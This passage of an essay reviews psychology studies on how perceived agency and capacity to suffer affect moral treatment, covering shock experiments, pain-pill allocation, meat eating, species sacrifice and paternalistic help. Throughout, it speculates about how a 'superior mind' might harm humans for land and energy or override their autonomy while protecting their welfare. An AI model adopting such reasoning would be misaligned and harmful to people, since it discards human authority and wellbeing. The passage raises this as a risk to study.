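### Two measures of agency

Gray and Wegner mostly measured agency by asking how intentional an act was and how much blame or praise the person deserved. Khamitov and colleagues object that neither requires much of a mind. A drunk who throws a punch intends to hit someone, and people will blame him for it, but the punch takes little planning or self-control. Khamitov and colleagues also point out that Gray and Wegner had linked moral agency to the abilities in the 2007 survey, including memory, thought and self-control. If people come to see wrongdoers as agents, they should rate them higher on these abilities, but they rate them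 lower.

Gray and Wegner could reply that a moral agent only has to be able to earn blame or praise, and by that standard a mugger has plenty of agency however impulsive he is. Khamitov and colleagues consider limiting the theory in this way. They answer that people see intentions in everyone, whether the act is good, bad or neutral, so intention is a poor way to tell moral agents from others. This is a good objection to relying on intention but a weaker one to relying on blame, because a mugger earns far more blame than a shop worker.

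Another possibility is that doing harm makes people seem powerful, even if it doesn't make them seem thoughtful. In an experiment by Gray, participants who wrote about a character doing harm could hold up a weight for longer than those who wrote about a character doing ordinary work. Khamitov and colleagues reply that this experiment measured people's own strength, not how they see others. In the taxi driver study, they also asked how tenacious, potent and energetic the driver seemed. The driver who tortured animals scored lower than the one who volunteered, though not clearly lower than the neutral driver, who played guitar.

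Khamitov and colleagues measured agency with seven questions, which covered planning and memory but also telling right from wrong, understanding other people's feelings and showing restraint. When they analyzed the answers about Ryan, the fraudster, the last three capacities grouped with most of the dehumanization questions, while planning, thinking and remembering formed a separate group. Participants could therefore give a criminal a low agency score because he seemed to have no conscience, without thinking him stupid. That would explain why Ryan scored 1.7 points below the teacher, even though stealing almost $127,000 from six clients over more than two years must have taken some planning.

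The two sides may both be right about wrongdoers. People can hold a criminal fully responsible, which is what Gray and Wegner measured, and still think he has poor judgment and no conscience, which is much of what Khamitov and colleagues measured. Typecasting would then be a theory about blame, and being less clever would help a person only by excusing what he did.

### What separates pity from contempt

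People who seem to lack reason can provoke either pity or contempt. Haslam notes that racist portrayals sometimes likened ethnic groups to children instead of animals. The groups supposedly still lacked qualities such as rationality and shame, but the writers called this innocence instead of savagery. So whether people feel pity or contempt must depend partly on something other than how capable the group seems.

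Whether the weak are protected or seen as lesser probably depends most on how harmful they seem. People gave little protection to muggers, to a man with a bottle of hot sauce and to animals that seemed cruel, while a stupid prisoner fared better than a corrupt one. The reason for the harm also matters. John kept more moral standing when he stole to eat than when he stole for fun. Infants have a great advantage because they can't do much damage, whereas adult humans kill animals in enormous numbers, often for food they could do without. A superior mind that judged harmfulness as people do might see humans as more like the muggers than the infants.

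Pity also requires the observer to notice the suffering. The doctors who operated on newborns cared about them but misjudged what they could feel. Someone who profits from others' pain, or wants an excuse for not helping them, has a motive to make the same mistake. Adults' suffering may be easier to notice than infants', because adults can describe what hurts. But slaves could describe it too, and their owners often didn't believe them or didn't care.

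Even a being that seems both harmless and able to feel may get less protection because it seems less intelligent. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* describes evidence that people tend to give higher moral status to beings that seem to have greater cognitive abilities. People are also more willing to accept killing an animal than killing a human for the greater good. This may be because they favor their own species, rather than because animals seem less intelligent. Either tendency would be a problem for humans if a superior mind shared it, since humans would be less intelligent than that mind and probably a different kind of being.

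Research on disability suggests that closer relationships can change how people see those with less ability. Haslam describes work by Bogdan and Taylor on what allows people to accept someone with a severe disability as fully human, such as attributing thoughts to the person, seeing them as a distinct individual, believing that they give something back, and making a place for them in a family or community. On their account, acceptance depends on seeing that the person can think and take part as well as suffer. Typecasting would instead predict that people protect someone with a disability because they see mainly a capacity to suffer.

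## Does being seen as a patient bring better treatment?

Families who accept a severely disabled relative show it in what they do every day, but most of the evidence about typecasting consists of ratings, such as how much a cut would hurt someone. The reply to the worry about a superior mind also works only if people treat a being better when they see it as able to suffer. The studies that come closest to testing this asked participants to choose whom to hurt, though the choice was usually hypothetical.

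### Shocks for a man without a shirt

In the last experiment of *More Than a Body*, Gray and colleagues had participants choose how often to give someone an electric shock. Their earlier experiments suggested that people see more feeling and less self-control in someone when they focus on the person's body. If so, people should be gentler with a man when they can see his bare skin.

Each participant briefly saw a partner, who was secretly working for the researchers, and then sat in a separate room. The participant tried all the tasks, which included counting dots, judging musical pitch and receiving a "very uncomfortable" shock on the wrist. Then the participant repeatedly chose which of two tasks the partner would do, and 40 of these choices included a shock. A Polaroid next to the screen showed the partner either in his normal clothes or without a shirt. So that the bare chest wouldn't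 seem odd, the researchers told participants that he had electrodes on it.

Participants who saw their partner without a shirt gave him 8.0 shocks on average, and those who saw him dressed gave him 13.7. The partner received no shocks, but participants thought he did, so the result is better evidence of how people behave than a survey would be.

However, the sample was very small. Of the 39 people who took part, the researchers left out two who were suspicious and two who quit because they didn't want to shock anyone. With the remaining 35, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 shock to about 11. The two who quit are arguably the clearest examples of sympathy changing what someone did, but neither average includes them.

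The researchers also told participants that their goal was to protect the partner, and that they should give as many shocks as seemed safe for him. The experiment therefore shows how people carry out a duty to protect someone, but gives little evidence of whether they would take on that duty without being told to. Participants had nothing to gain from an extra shock except pleasing the researchers, who had said they were very interested in that task.

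The researchers also didn't ask how much pain participants thought the man would feel. Those who saw him shirtless did think of him more as a body and less as a mind. But a bare chest might also make people worry about his heart, or make him look cold and exposed. Any of these could make someone more careful without changing their view of his mind.

The gentler treatment may also depend on a lack of hostility. Gray and colleagues mention brain-imaging research in which men looked at pictures of sexualized women. Only those with hostile attitudes toward women showed less activity in brain areas people use to think about minds.

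### Pain pills for Mother Teresa

Gray and Wegner introduced the last of their 2009 studies with a thought experiment about an ice cream shop. A man and a child both want a cone, but there is only enough ice cream for one. Most people would give it to the child, who would presumably enjoy it more. If the ice cream tasted awful, the same reasoning would favor giving it to the man.

The study used an imaginary drug called Salinex, which causes a few minutes of pain and has no lasting effects. One tablet causes slight discomfort and four cause intense pain. The 82 participants divided three tablets between the two people in every possible pair from a list of seven: an orphan, a victim of date rape, a high school teacher, a radiology technician, Mother Teresa, the Dalai Lama and the serial killer Ted Bundy. For about half the participants, the drug caused pleasure instead.

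Participants gave the orphan and the rape victim the least pain and the most pleasure. They gave Bundy the most pain and the least pleasure, but they also gave Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama more pain and less pleasure than the teacher and the technician. One participant reasoned that the Dalai Lama could "take the pain" after everything he had done.

The saints' disadvantage was much clearer for pleasure than for pain. Being a saint instead of an ordinary person explained 57% of the relevant variance in pleasure pills but only 15% in pain pills. Participants could have treated the saints this way without believing that saints feel less. They may have thought that a nun and a monk wouldn't want a drug that causes pleasure, or that people who devote their lives to others would volunteer to take the pain.

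The design also made small preferences look important. Nobody can divide three tablets evenly without breaking one, so participants had to favor someone in every pair. The instructions reminded them that some people may be more sensitive than others, which practically told them to base their choices on sensitivity. Gray and Wegner acknowledge that they designed the study to highlight sensitivity, and that other studies should test how much people rely on it spontaneously. They do report that some participants laughed nervously as they gave pain to the saints, so at least these participants weren't just trying to make a good impression.

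The treatment of the orphan is more relevant to the worry about a superior mind than the treatment of the saints. It suggests that people who have to cause some pain will spare those who seem most easily hurt. But the orphan and the rape victim were unfortunate, not unintelligent. Participants also could only divide pain between other people, and couldn't take a tablet themselves or pay to have fewer tablets.

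### A budget for ten cows

In *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind*, Potocka and Bielecki (2023) did make kindness cost money, though the money was imaginary. Their experiment was about instrumental violence, which is harm people do to achieve another goal, such as profit.

The researchers divided 471 Polish adults into three groups. One group read about the capacity of cows and pigs to feel pain, fear and hunger. Another read about the animals' anger, joy, pleasure and personalities, and a control group read about colors. Everyone wrote a short social media post about their text and then rated farm animals on the 18 mental capacities from the 2007 survey.

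Participants then imagined raising ten cows or pigs and selling them for 23,000 zloty. They chose how much of this to spend on the animals' food, shelter, veterinary care and other needs, keeping the rest as profit. The most generous option cost 18,000 zloty, leaving a profit of 5,000. The researchers counted lower spending as more violent.

Participants who had read about animals' feelings made less violent choices than the control group. The more feeling participants saw in the animals, the less violent their choices tended to be. How much agency they saw made no difference once the researchers had adjusted for how much feeling they saw. This gives some support to the typecasting reply, because it suggests that a being's poor planning doesn't count against it as long as people think it can feel.

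But the effect was small. The texts and the two kinds of perceived mind together explained 4% of the variance in how people divided the money. The texts had no clear overall effect on whether people accepted practices such as raising cattle for meat, although people who saw more feeling in animals accepted these practices less.

One comparison also fits the explanation poorly. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average rating for experience was 3.71 in the control group, 3.87 among those who read about pain and 4.18 among those who read about joy. If seeing more feeling leads to better treatment, the group that read about joy should have been the most generous, but it was no more generous than the group that read about pain. Potocka and Bielecki suggest that pain, fear and hunger matter most because they are what people want to spare animals. This is plausible, but testing it would take another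 experiment. The texts also raised perceived agency about as much as perceived experience, so the researchers could separate the two only by statistical adjustment.

People with real money at stake may be less generous. Potocka and Bielecki cite research finding that farmers, breeders and dog trainers with financial goals were more likely than the general public to condone or commit violence against animals. Even the kindest participant in this experiment was raising animals for sale.

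### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) argue that instrumental and moral violence depend on different views of the victim. In instrumental violence, people knowingly harm a victim to get something else, without necessarily wanting the victim to suffer. *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, a Behavioral Scientist article about the research, gives the example of shooting someone to steal their money. In moral violence, people harm a victim because they think the victim deserves it, as when someone beats up a man for hurting a child and wants him to suffer.

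Rai and colleagues expected that seeing less mind in a victim would make it easier to harm them for gain, but not to harm them as punishment. People who want to punish someone have a reason to see a full mind in that person, because someone without one couldn't deserve the punishment, feel it or understand it. The researchers measured dehumanization only by asking how capable the victim was of planning, feeling pain, loving, hating and so on, to avoid confusing it with dislike.

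The first two studies were surveys. In one, of 187 people, those who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and animals approved more of sweatshop goods and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39). Their approval of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers was unrelated to how much mind they saw in them (−0.01). The other survey asked 101 people about military drone strikes. People who saw less mind in the victims approved more of the strikes when the victims were Iraqi civilians killed as collateral damage (−0.34), but not when they were terrorists (0.11).

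Three experiments, each with about 350 to 360 people, compared harming someone for money with harming him because he behaved badly. In one, participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man, while others read that he was John, a 29-year-old with brown hair who was "ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure." In the other two, participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or because he was evil, and then rated his mind. Others rated his mind without imagining any harm.

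| Average rating | Money | Bad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to break the thumb of "John" (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 4.13 |
| Willingness to break the thumb of "a man" (1 to 7) | 4.64 | 4.04 |
| Mind seen in a stranger, no harm imagined (1 to 5) | 4.46 | 3.78 |
| Mind seen in a stranger, harm imagined (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Mind seen in a sleeping stranger, no harm imagined (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 2.98 |
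| Mind seen in a sleeping stranger, harm imagined (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 3.60 |

Participants were more willing to break an anonymous man's thumb than that of a man named John, but only when the motive was money. They saw less mind in a stranger when they imagined pricking him for $10, but more mind in an evil stranger when they imagined pricking him while he was asleep, as if they needed him to understand what was happening.

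The thumb experiment is the weakest of the three. The gap between the two motives was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.086). Leaving out a man's name and personality also isn't the same as denying that he can feel, since everyone knows that breaking a man's thumb hurts. The experiment may just show that it is easier to harm someone we know nothing about. Even when the victim was John, the average willingness to break his thumb for $2 million was close to the middle of the scale.

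The worry about a superior mind is more about harm for gain than harm as punishment. A builder who drains a pond doesn't hate the frogs, and may not think about them at all. A superior mind might have no quarrel with humans but want the land and energy they use. The research by Rai and colleagues suggests that seeing that a victim can feel restrains this kind of harm, so the typecasting reply would help where humans might need it most. It would help much less against a mind that wanted to punish humans for the harm they do, since someone who wants revenge wants the victim to feel it.

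In the survey about sweatshops and animal experiments, seeing less agency in the victims predicted approval of these practices at least as well (−0.41) as seeing less experience (−0.35). According to the typecasting reply, beings with less agency should get more protection. People who saw little agency probably saw little feeling too, and the Polish experiment suggests that feeling may be what matters. If so, seeming less capable doesn't bring any extra protection, and at best it does no harm.

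Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, dispute the idea that dehumanization matters only when people harm others for gain. They combined earlier studies covering 128,022 participants and added new surveys about four violent conflicts, including the war between Russia and Ukraine. People who openly denied that a group is fully human, for example by placing it low on a drawing of apes evolving into humans, were more likely to support violence against it, even after the researchers adjusted for how much people disliked the group. Landry and colleagues argue that people who see a group as subhuman may also see it as a threat that can't change, so that killing its members seems righteous.

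Both teams could be right, because they measured different things. Someone can openly call a group subhuman and still believe that its members feel pain. Landry and colleagues suggest that people may harm others for gain when they deny that their victims have minds, and as punishment when they openly deny their victims' humanity. If so, a being that people believe can suffer may still be mistreated if they also see it as vermin.

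### What meat eaters see in a cow

In the pin experiment, people saw less mind in a stranger just after they imagined hurting him for $10. If people see less feeling in a being when they could gain from harming it, perceived feeling may no longer keep victims safe when they need protection. Researchers have studied this mostly in meat eaters, since many like animals and disapprove of hurting them.

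In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues had students rate 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies. After excluding vegetarians, they found that the more mind an animal seemed to have, the less willing people were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42 across the animals) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80).

This could be because people avoid eating animals with minds, or because they see less mind in the animals they already eat. To test the second possibility, the researchers showed 66 meat eaters a picture of a cow or a sheep and said it would spend its time eating grass. Later they showed them a picture of the other animal and said it would be killed and butchered. Participants saw less mind in the animal that was going to be killed (4.08 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale).

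*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated both studies with 959 American meat eaters. The correlation between perceived mind and edibility was −0.45, almost the same as before. Participants again attributed less mind to the animal bound for slaughter, though the gap was smaller (4.66 against 4.81, *d* = 0.30).

But in both versions, the animal that was going to be killed always came second, and people may give lower ratings the second time they answer 15 questions about a farm animal. Bastian and colleagues largely solved this problem in another experiment. They had 120 students rate a cow or a sheep, do an unrelated task and then write an essay about how beef or lamb gets to the supermarket. The students wrote in front of a plate of roast meat or a bowl of apples, which they expected to taste afterwards. They then rated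 the animal whose meat they had written about.

Mind ratings barely changed among students who expected to eat an apple (from 4.40 to 4.38) but fell among those who expected to eat meat (from 4.31 to 4.03). Both groups had thought about where meat comes from, so the expectation of eating meat is the only easy explanation for the difference. The students whose ratings fell more also reported slightly less negative emotion, which fits the idea that seeing less mind in an animal makes people more comfortable eating it.

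Eating meat may have a similar effect. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave participants either dried beef or dried nuts. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals and ascribed lower moral status to a cow.

These results support the idea that people adjust what they see to suit what they want. But the adjustment was about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, which seems far too small to explain why people eat meat. In the American replication, participants rated even the cow or lamb bound for slaughter above the middle of the scale. Most of them evidently ate meat despite thinking that the animal had some degree of mind.

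Another result from Jacobs and colleagues supports this. The correlation of −0.45 compares animals, and shows that people would rather eat a prawn than a gorilla. The researchers also compared people, using each participant's average ratings of eight animals. Those who saw more mind in animals thought it was more wrong to eat them (0.24) and expected to feel worse about doing so (0.25), but were almost as willing to eat them as other participants were (−0.06). Some people give high ratings to everything, which could hide part of the link between seeing more mind in animals and being less willing to eat them. Even so, among these meat eaters, seeing more mind in animals was linked much more strongly to expecting to feel bad about eating them than to being unwilling to eat them.

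### What slaughter and crime figures can show

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for meat each year, according to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations. Most of them are chickens. Many people believe that farm animals feel pain, so this belief is compatible with killing on this scale.

The number of animals killed for meat doesn't show how much people think the animals can feel, or whether that view has changed. The total depends on population, income, the price of feed and the size of the animals. If a country switches from beef to chicken, it will kill far more animals for the same amount of meat, even if nobody has changed their mind about cows or chickens. Most people who buy the meat never see the animals alive, so sympathy has little chance to affect what they do.

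Crime figures are more relevant to how people treat humans who seem less capable. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that people with cognitive disabilities experienced about 80 violent crimes per 1,000 people a year from 2017 to 2019, compared with about 12 for people without disabilities. Although survey participants saw Matthew, the man with an intellectual disability, as especially able to feel pain, people like him are much more likely than people without disabilities to be victims of violent crime.

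These figures are compatible with the surveys, because the people who commit violent crimes are a small minority and may not think like everyone else. An offender may choose someone who seems easy to overpower or unlikely to be believed, and may know that the attack will hurt. The category is also much broader than intellectual disability. It covers anyone who has serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions, including some people whose difficulties began after an attack. Poverty and dependence on other people could also explain part of the gap. Still, the figures show that seeming vulnerable can attract people who want to take advantage of it, as well as people who want to help.

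### When sympathy becomes expensive

Seeing someone as able to feel made the most difference when kindness required no sacrifice. Nobody in the shock experiment gave up money by sparing the partner, and nobody lost anything by giving a pain pill to Ted Bundy instead of an orphan. In the Polish experiment, where generosity reduced an imaginary profit, the effect was small. When the reward was $2 million, many people said they would break the thumb of a man with a name and a personality. Most meat eaters, who enjoy meat several times a week, keep eating it even if they think animals have minds.

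Other things probably matter besides the amount at stake. Eating meat is normal, someone else does the killing, and one person's decision to stop would save few animals, so it is easy to feel sorry for an animal and keep eating meat as before. People who had to kill the pigs themselves might well eat less bacon.

People sometimes sacrifice a lot to protect those who can't protect themselves. Parents lose years of sleep caring for their infants, but they do so partly out of love, not only because infants can suffer. People sacrifice much less for strangers. Seeing a being as able to suffer does lead people to treat it better, but often not enough to make them give up a benefit they want. If a superior mind treated humans the same way, human welfare would depend on how much it wanted whatever humans were using.

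None of these experiments measured how heavily people weigh a victim's perceived suffering against money. A researcher could test this by offering people different amounts, from $10 to $2 million, to harm one of several victims who differ only in how much they seem to feel. If people demanded only slightly more to harm the victim who seemed to feel the most, being seen as a patient would be weak protection against anyone with a lot to gain.

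## What sort of protection does a patient get?

People can care a lot about sparing an animal pain and still have few qualms about killing it. Vets routinely put down sick dogs to spare them suffering, and most owners see this as a kindness. An adult human with the same illness would expect the doctor to ask first. Studies of killing, sacrifice and unwanted help suggest what people protect in beings they see mainly as moral patients.

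### Torture or a painless death

In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, Simon Myers, Jesse Preston and Adam Sanborn asked about 470 people in three studies how bad it is to torture various beings and how bad it is to kill them painlessly. In the first study, 149 people from the United States and Canada compared two people who harm others for fun. One shoots random victims in the head, killing them instantly and painlessly. The other captures random victims, tortures them for a short time and lets them go. Half the participants read that the victims were animals, and half read that they were people.

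Participants answered on a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse). The average was 3.00 for animals and 4.53 for people. This gap is large (*d* = 0.79), but the average for people is only about half a point above the midpoint of 4, and participants disagreed a lot.

In the second study, 161 psychology students at the University of Warwick made the same comparison for 11 animals, from an ant to an orangutan, and 11 humans, including a baby, a child, a chief executive, a person with a severe mental disability and "you." The students thought torture was worse than killing for every animal. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they also thought so for seven of the humans, and they judged neither act clearly worse for the other four (the accountant, the chief executive, the doctor and the teacher). So the study confirmed that people worry more about killing when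 the victim is human, but not that they think killing a human is worse than torturing one.

The students also rated how well each victim could think (agency) and feel (experience). On the study's six-point scale, each extra point of perceived agency went with an answer 0.21 points closer to "killing is much worse," and each extra point of perceived experience went with an answer 0.12 points closer to "torture is much worse." Myers and colleagues had expected this because only a being that can feel can suffer under torture, while death also ends a being's plans, and a being with more agency has more plans to lose.

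Perceived mind explained only part of the difference between humans and animals. The average gap fell from 0.57 points to 0.32 after the researchers adjusted for agency and experience. They attribute the rest to speciesism, which means giving a being more or less value solely because of its species.

Another possibility is that killing an animal seems less bad than torturing it because killing is more familiar. People kill animals for food and sport, but almost nobody defends torturing them. The researchers found that the preference for killing over torture was stronger for animals that people don't farm. They think this fits an explanation based on social norms, but if familiarity with slaughter made killing seem more acceptable, we would expect the preference to be stronger for cows and chickens.

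Among the humans, the baby, the child and the person with a disability got the answers most like those for animals. This could mean that people put less value on the lives of humans who can't reason well, but Myers and colleagues think it more likely that the students felt stronger empathy when they imagined these victims being tortured. The students' answers about themselves support this explanation, because they rated their own agency among the highest of all the humans, yet clearly thought it would be worse for someone to torture them than to kill them.

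The scale can't settle the matter because it only compares two harms to the same victim. A student could answer that torturing a baby is much worse than killing one either because they think killing a baby is less serious than killing an adult, or because they think torturing a baby is about the worst thing anyone can do.

The third study tested the two harms separately. Another 163 students imagined two criminals who had each captured a victim, and said which criminal they would stop, which act was worse, which criminal was more evil and which deserved more punishment. They did this for every pair from a list of seven victims. One group read that the criminals planned to kill their victims painlessly, and the other group read that they planned to torture their victims and then let them go. In the table, a positive score means students judged harm to that victim more severely, on average,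 than harm to the others. Agency and experience are on five-point scales.

| Victim | Agency | Experience | Torture | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.89 | 4.92 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Orangutan | 4.21 | 4.30 | +0.44 | +0.53 |
| Dog | 3.65 | 4.08 | +0.35 | +0.51 |
| Cow | 2.80 | 3.17 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Octopus | 3.11 | 2.85 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Pigeon | 2.45 | 2.58 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Ant | 2.66 | 2.19 | −1.01 | −1.01 |

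The more feeling students saw in a victim, the more they condemned both torturing it and killing it. Perceived agency made no difference to either judgment once the researchers adjusted for perceived feeling. Students also condemned killing a person more than perceived feeling alone would predict, but there was little sign of this for torture.

This gives some support to the typecasting reply, because it suggests that a being's capacity to feel can protect its life as well as its comfort. But it is hard to reconcile with the second study, in which agency made killing seem relatively worse. Ratings of agency and experience had a correlation of 0.82, so the third study was unlikely to separate their effects. Its questions about experience also covered guilt, compassion and empathy, which take some thought. A being that could feel pain but not much else would have scored low, so the study doesn't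 show that sensitivity to pain is enough to protect a life. The only human on the list was "a person," so the study also provides no evidence about children or people with disabilities.

### Ten lives for a hundred

People harm one being to benefit another, as in medical research, more often than they kill for fun. Most people think it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Philosophers call a rule against harming the innocent, even for a good end, a deontological constraint. Under utilitarianism, by contrast, the right act is whichever does the most good overall. Robert Nozick discussed a compromise, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people," in which these constraints protect only humans. An animal's suffering would still count, but it would be permissible to kill one pig to save two.

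Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, tested whether people think this way. In the first of ten studies, 905 Americans read about a virus that was going to kill 100 individuals. The only way to save them was to find a vaccine by infecting ten healthy ones, who would die. Participants rated this from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). The average was 2.85 when everyone involved was human, 4.35 for dogs and 4.85 for pigs. About 65% said it could never be right to sacrifice ten humans, however many others this saved, compared with 36% for dogs and 25% for pigs.

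So Nozick's slogan exaggerates the difference. If people were simply utilitarian about animals, nearly everyone would approve of losing ten dogs to save a hundred. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people apply the same kind of constraint to animals, but less strongly, and that it gets weaker the less they value the animal.

How people rank species by value also affects which ones they would sacrifice for others. When 142 people considered killing ten individuals of one species to save a hundred of another, they mostly approved of killing pigs to save humans (5.78) and strongly disapproved of killing humans to save pigs (1.83). About 84% said that no number of pigs could justify killing the humans. This pattern would be less reassuring for humans if they were the lower-ranked species.

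In another study, 557 people gave their views on humans, pigs and chairs. On a seven-point scale, they mostly agreed that it is acceptable to own a pig (5.76) but not a human (1.43). They also tended to agree that one pig could easily replace another (4.46), but strongly disagreed that this was true of humans (1.75). A farmer who thinks pigs are replaceable might still keep every pig warm, fed and free of pain, and see nothing wrong in killing one as long as another takes its place.

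Most of these judgments were hypothetical, but one study gave people a chance to act. The researchers told 200 Oxford students about a planned medical experiment that would hurt 50 infants or 50 young pigs, without lasting harm, to help thousands of others of the same kind. An activist group supposedly wanted to stop it. When the subjects were infants, 38% of students wrote arguments for the group to use, and students donated an average of 52 pence of their £3 payment. When the subjects were pigs, 19% wrote arguments and the average donation was 21 pence. Even the infants got limited support, and on average students rated the research on them as slightly more justified than not (4.34 on a seven-point scale).

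People might protect humans more because humans seem to feel more. To test this, Caviola and colleagues compared puppies that feel pain intensely with patients in a vegetative state who will never feel anything again. The 201 participants said they would find it more unpleasant to harm the puppies. But they rated killing ten puppies to save a hundred as more acceptable (3.80) than killing ten patients to save a hundred (3.10).

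Greater intelligence doesn't fully explain the difference either. In a study of 233 people, participants thought it was more acceptable to sacrifice chimpanzees (4.43) than humans with severe cognitive impairments (3.47), even though they saw the chimpanzees as more intelligent and about equally able to suffer. Similarly, in *Becoming speciesist* (Caviola and Wilks, 2025), most adults prioritized helping the human even when the chimpanzee had clearly greater cognitive abilities and the same capacity to feel.

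A human with almost no agency can therefore have strong protection against being sacrificed, but apparently not because people see that human as a moral patient, since the vegetative patients couldn't suffer at all. Their protection seems to have depended largely on belonging to the same species as the people judging them.

### Why thinking can matter as well as feeling

Caviola and colleagues invented a species from another planet, the Atlans, to keep familiar species out of the comparison. Their 625 participants read either that Atlans have language, culture and plans for the distant future or that they act purely on instinct. Participants also read either that Atlans feel pain, pleasure and other emotions or that they feel none of these. Everyone then judged whether it was right to kill ten Atlans to save a hundred. A higher score means participants found the sacrifice more acceptable.

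| | Atlans feel nothing | Atlans feel pain and pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Act on instinct | 4.44 | 4.33 |
| Think and plan | 3.95 | 3.90 |

Participants gave about half a point more protection to Atlans who could think, and the capacity to feel made no clear difference. This counts against the typecasting reply. If a superior mind saw humans the way these participants saw the instinctive Atlans, humans' apparent ability to suffer would not make up for their apparent inability to think.

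The result supports an earlier paper, *The Two Sources of Moral Standing* (Sytsma and Machery, 2012), which argues from a series of experiments that people use agency and experience as independent cues to moral standing. This could explain a long disagreement between utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham, who stressed the capacity to suffer, and Immanuel Kant, who stressed reason. It would also fit the 2007 survey of thirteen minds, where both qualities were correlated with wanting to save a character from destruction.

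Theriault and Young (2014), in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology*, describe three of the experiments, which were about research that kills its subjects. When the subjects were monkeys, participants' judgments depended on experience and not on agency. When the subjects belonged to a newly discovered alien race, judgments depended on agency instead. For a single alien, agency mattered again and experience had a small effect. Theriault and Young suggest that experience may count for more when people think about an individual than about a group.

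But aliens may be a poor guide to how people judge real beings. Someone who has opinions and a culture but never feels anything is hard to imagine, and some participants may not have taken the description seriously. Caviola and colleagues also suspect that their description of feeling was too narrow because it left out consciousness. Outside these experiments, *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (2026) reports a survey of 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, moral standing was more closely related to the perceived capacity for pleasure and pain than to agency or other abilities.

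Both cues could still matter, with feeling mattering more in most cases. Agency may count for more when the question is whether others may use a being for their own purposes. Sytsma and Machery's historical example is a debate in Valladolid, Spain, in 1550 and 1551, about whether the Spanish could rightly enslave the indigenous people of the Americas. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that they were uncivilized. Bartolomé de las Casas pointed to their languages, laws and complex societies. Theriault and Young point out that the debate was not about whether indigenous people could suffer. A papal decree of 1537 had already opposed enslaving them, partly because they could understand the Catholic faith. Forced labor still continued for generations, so winning the argument about reason did not bring much protection.

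Theriault and Young suggest how agency could protect someone. If a person we consider rational complains of mistreatment, we have to deal with the complaint or find a good reason not to, but we feel free to overrule a child who says that having to eat broccoli is mistreatment. On this account, those who don't seem rational can get plenty of sympathy when they are in pain, but their objections carry less weight.

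### Help without a choice

Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017), in *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself*, compared help that lets people decide for themselves, such as cash, with paternalistic help, such as food parcels or a ban on large sugary drinks, which restricts their choices. They expected people to prefer paternalistic help for those who seem to have less agency.

In one of their nine experiments, 202 Americans read about the people of an African country that the researchers called Nia. Everyone got the same facts, but the wording made the Nians seem either capable or incapable. For example, some participants read that 86% of Nians can read and write, and others that 14% can't. The researchers also varied how poor the Nians seemed. Each participant then got a 25-cent bonus to keep or share with two charities, GiveDirectly and the Red Cross. GiveDirectly gives poor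 people cash, and the researchers used the Red Cross as an example of a charity that mostly provides goods and services.

When the Nians seemed capable, participants gave an average of 2 cents more to GiveDirectly than to the Red Cross. When the Nians seemed incapable, participants gave 1 cent more to the Red Cross than to GiveDirectly. The total donation was almost the same in both cases (8 and 9 cents). The total changed with how poor the Nians seemed, which had no clear effect on the choice of charity. So participants were about as generous to the Nians when they seemed incapable, but trusted them less with the money.

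These are tiny sums, and the wording explained only about 2% of the variance in how participants divided their donations. But it had a large effect on how likely they thought the Nians were to waste cash (4.14 on a seven-point scale for those who seemed incapable, against 2.58). In another experiment, 518 visitors to a Chicago museum voted on which of two charities should get $1,000. They too leaned toward the paternalistic one when the recipients sounded less competent.

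People can want to restrict others without thinking they are stupid. In other experiments in the series, participants thought paternalistic policies would work better for other adults than for themselves, so they treated other adults a little like children. Participants became more open to restrictions on their own eating the day after Thanksgiving, when many had just eaten too much. The researchers also found that receiving paternalistic help makes people look less capable. Restrictions could therefore seem more justified the longer they last, even if the people under them have not changed.

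There can be good reasons to overrule someone who can't judge a risk, as parents do every day. The danger is in who gets to decide which people are incapable. Schroeder and colleagues quote an 1868 court case, *Rogers v. Higgins*, that classed "idiots, minors, or married women" as incapable. The married women could presumably have told the court that they managed their own affairs well enough, but a court can easily dismiss such an objection once it has decided that the person making it lacks judgment.

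People don't usually think that adults lose their right to decide whenever someone else knows better. In *Once More Without Feeling*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discusses a distinction between a morality of humanity, which protects beings that can fare well or badly, and a morality of respect, which recognizes the authority of rational agents to run their own lives, even unwisely. Many animals plausibly fall under only the first. A superior mind could put humans in the same position, with their welfare protected but their authority over their own lives not recognized.

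### A dog, a child and an adult

Suppose a dog, a six-year-old and an adult live beside a busy road. Someone could hurt one of them for fun, kill one painlessly, kill one to make a vaccine for others, or lock one indoors because the traffic is dangerous. The table shows how much we can infer from the experiments about what people would think of each act. The ratings for killing ten to save a hundred use a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right).

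| Act | Dog | Child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
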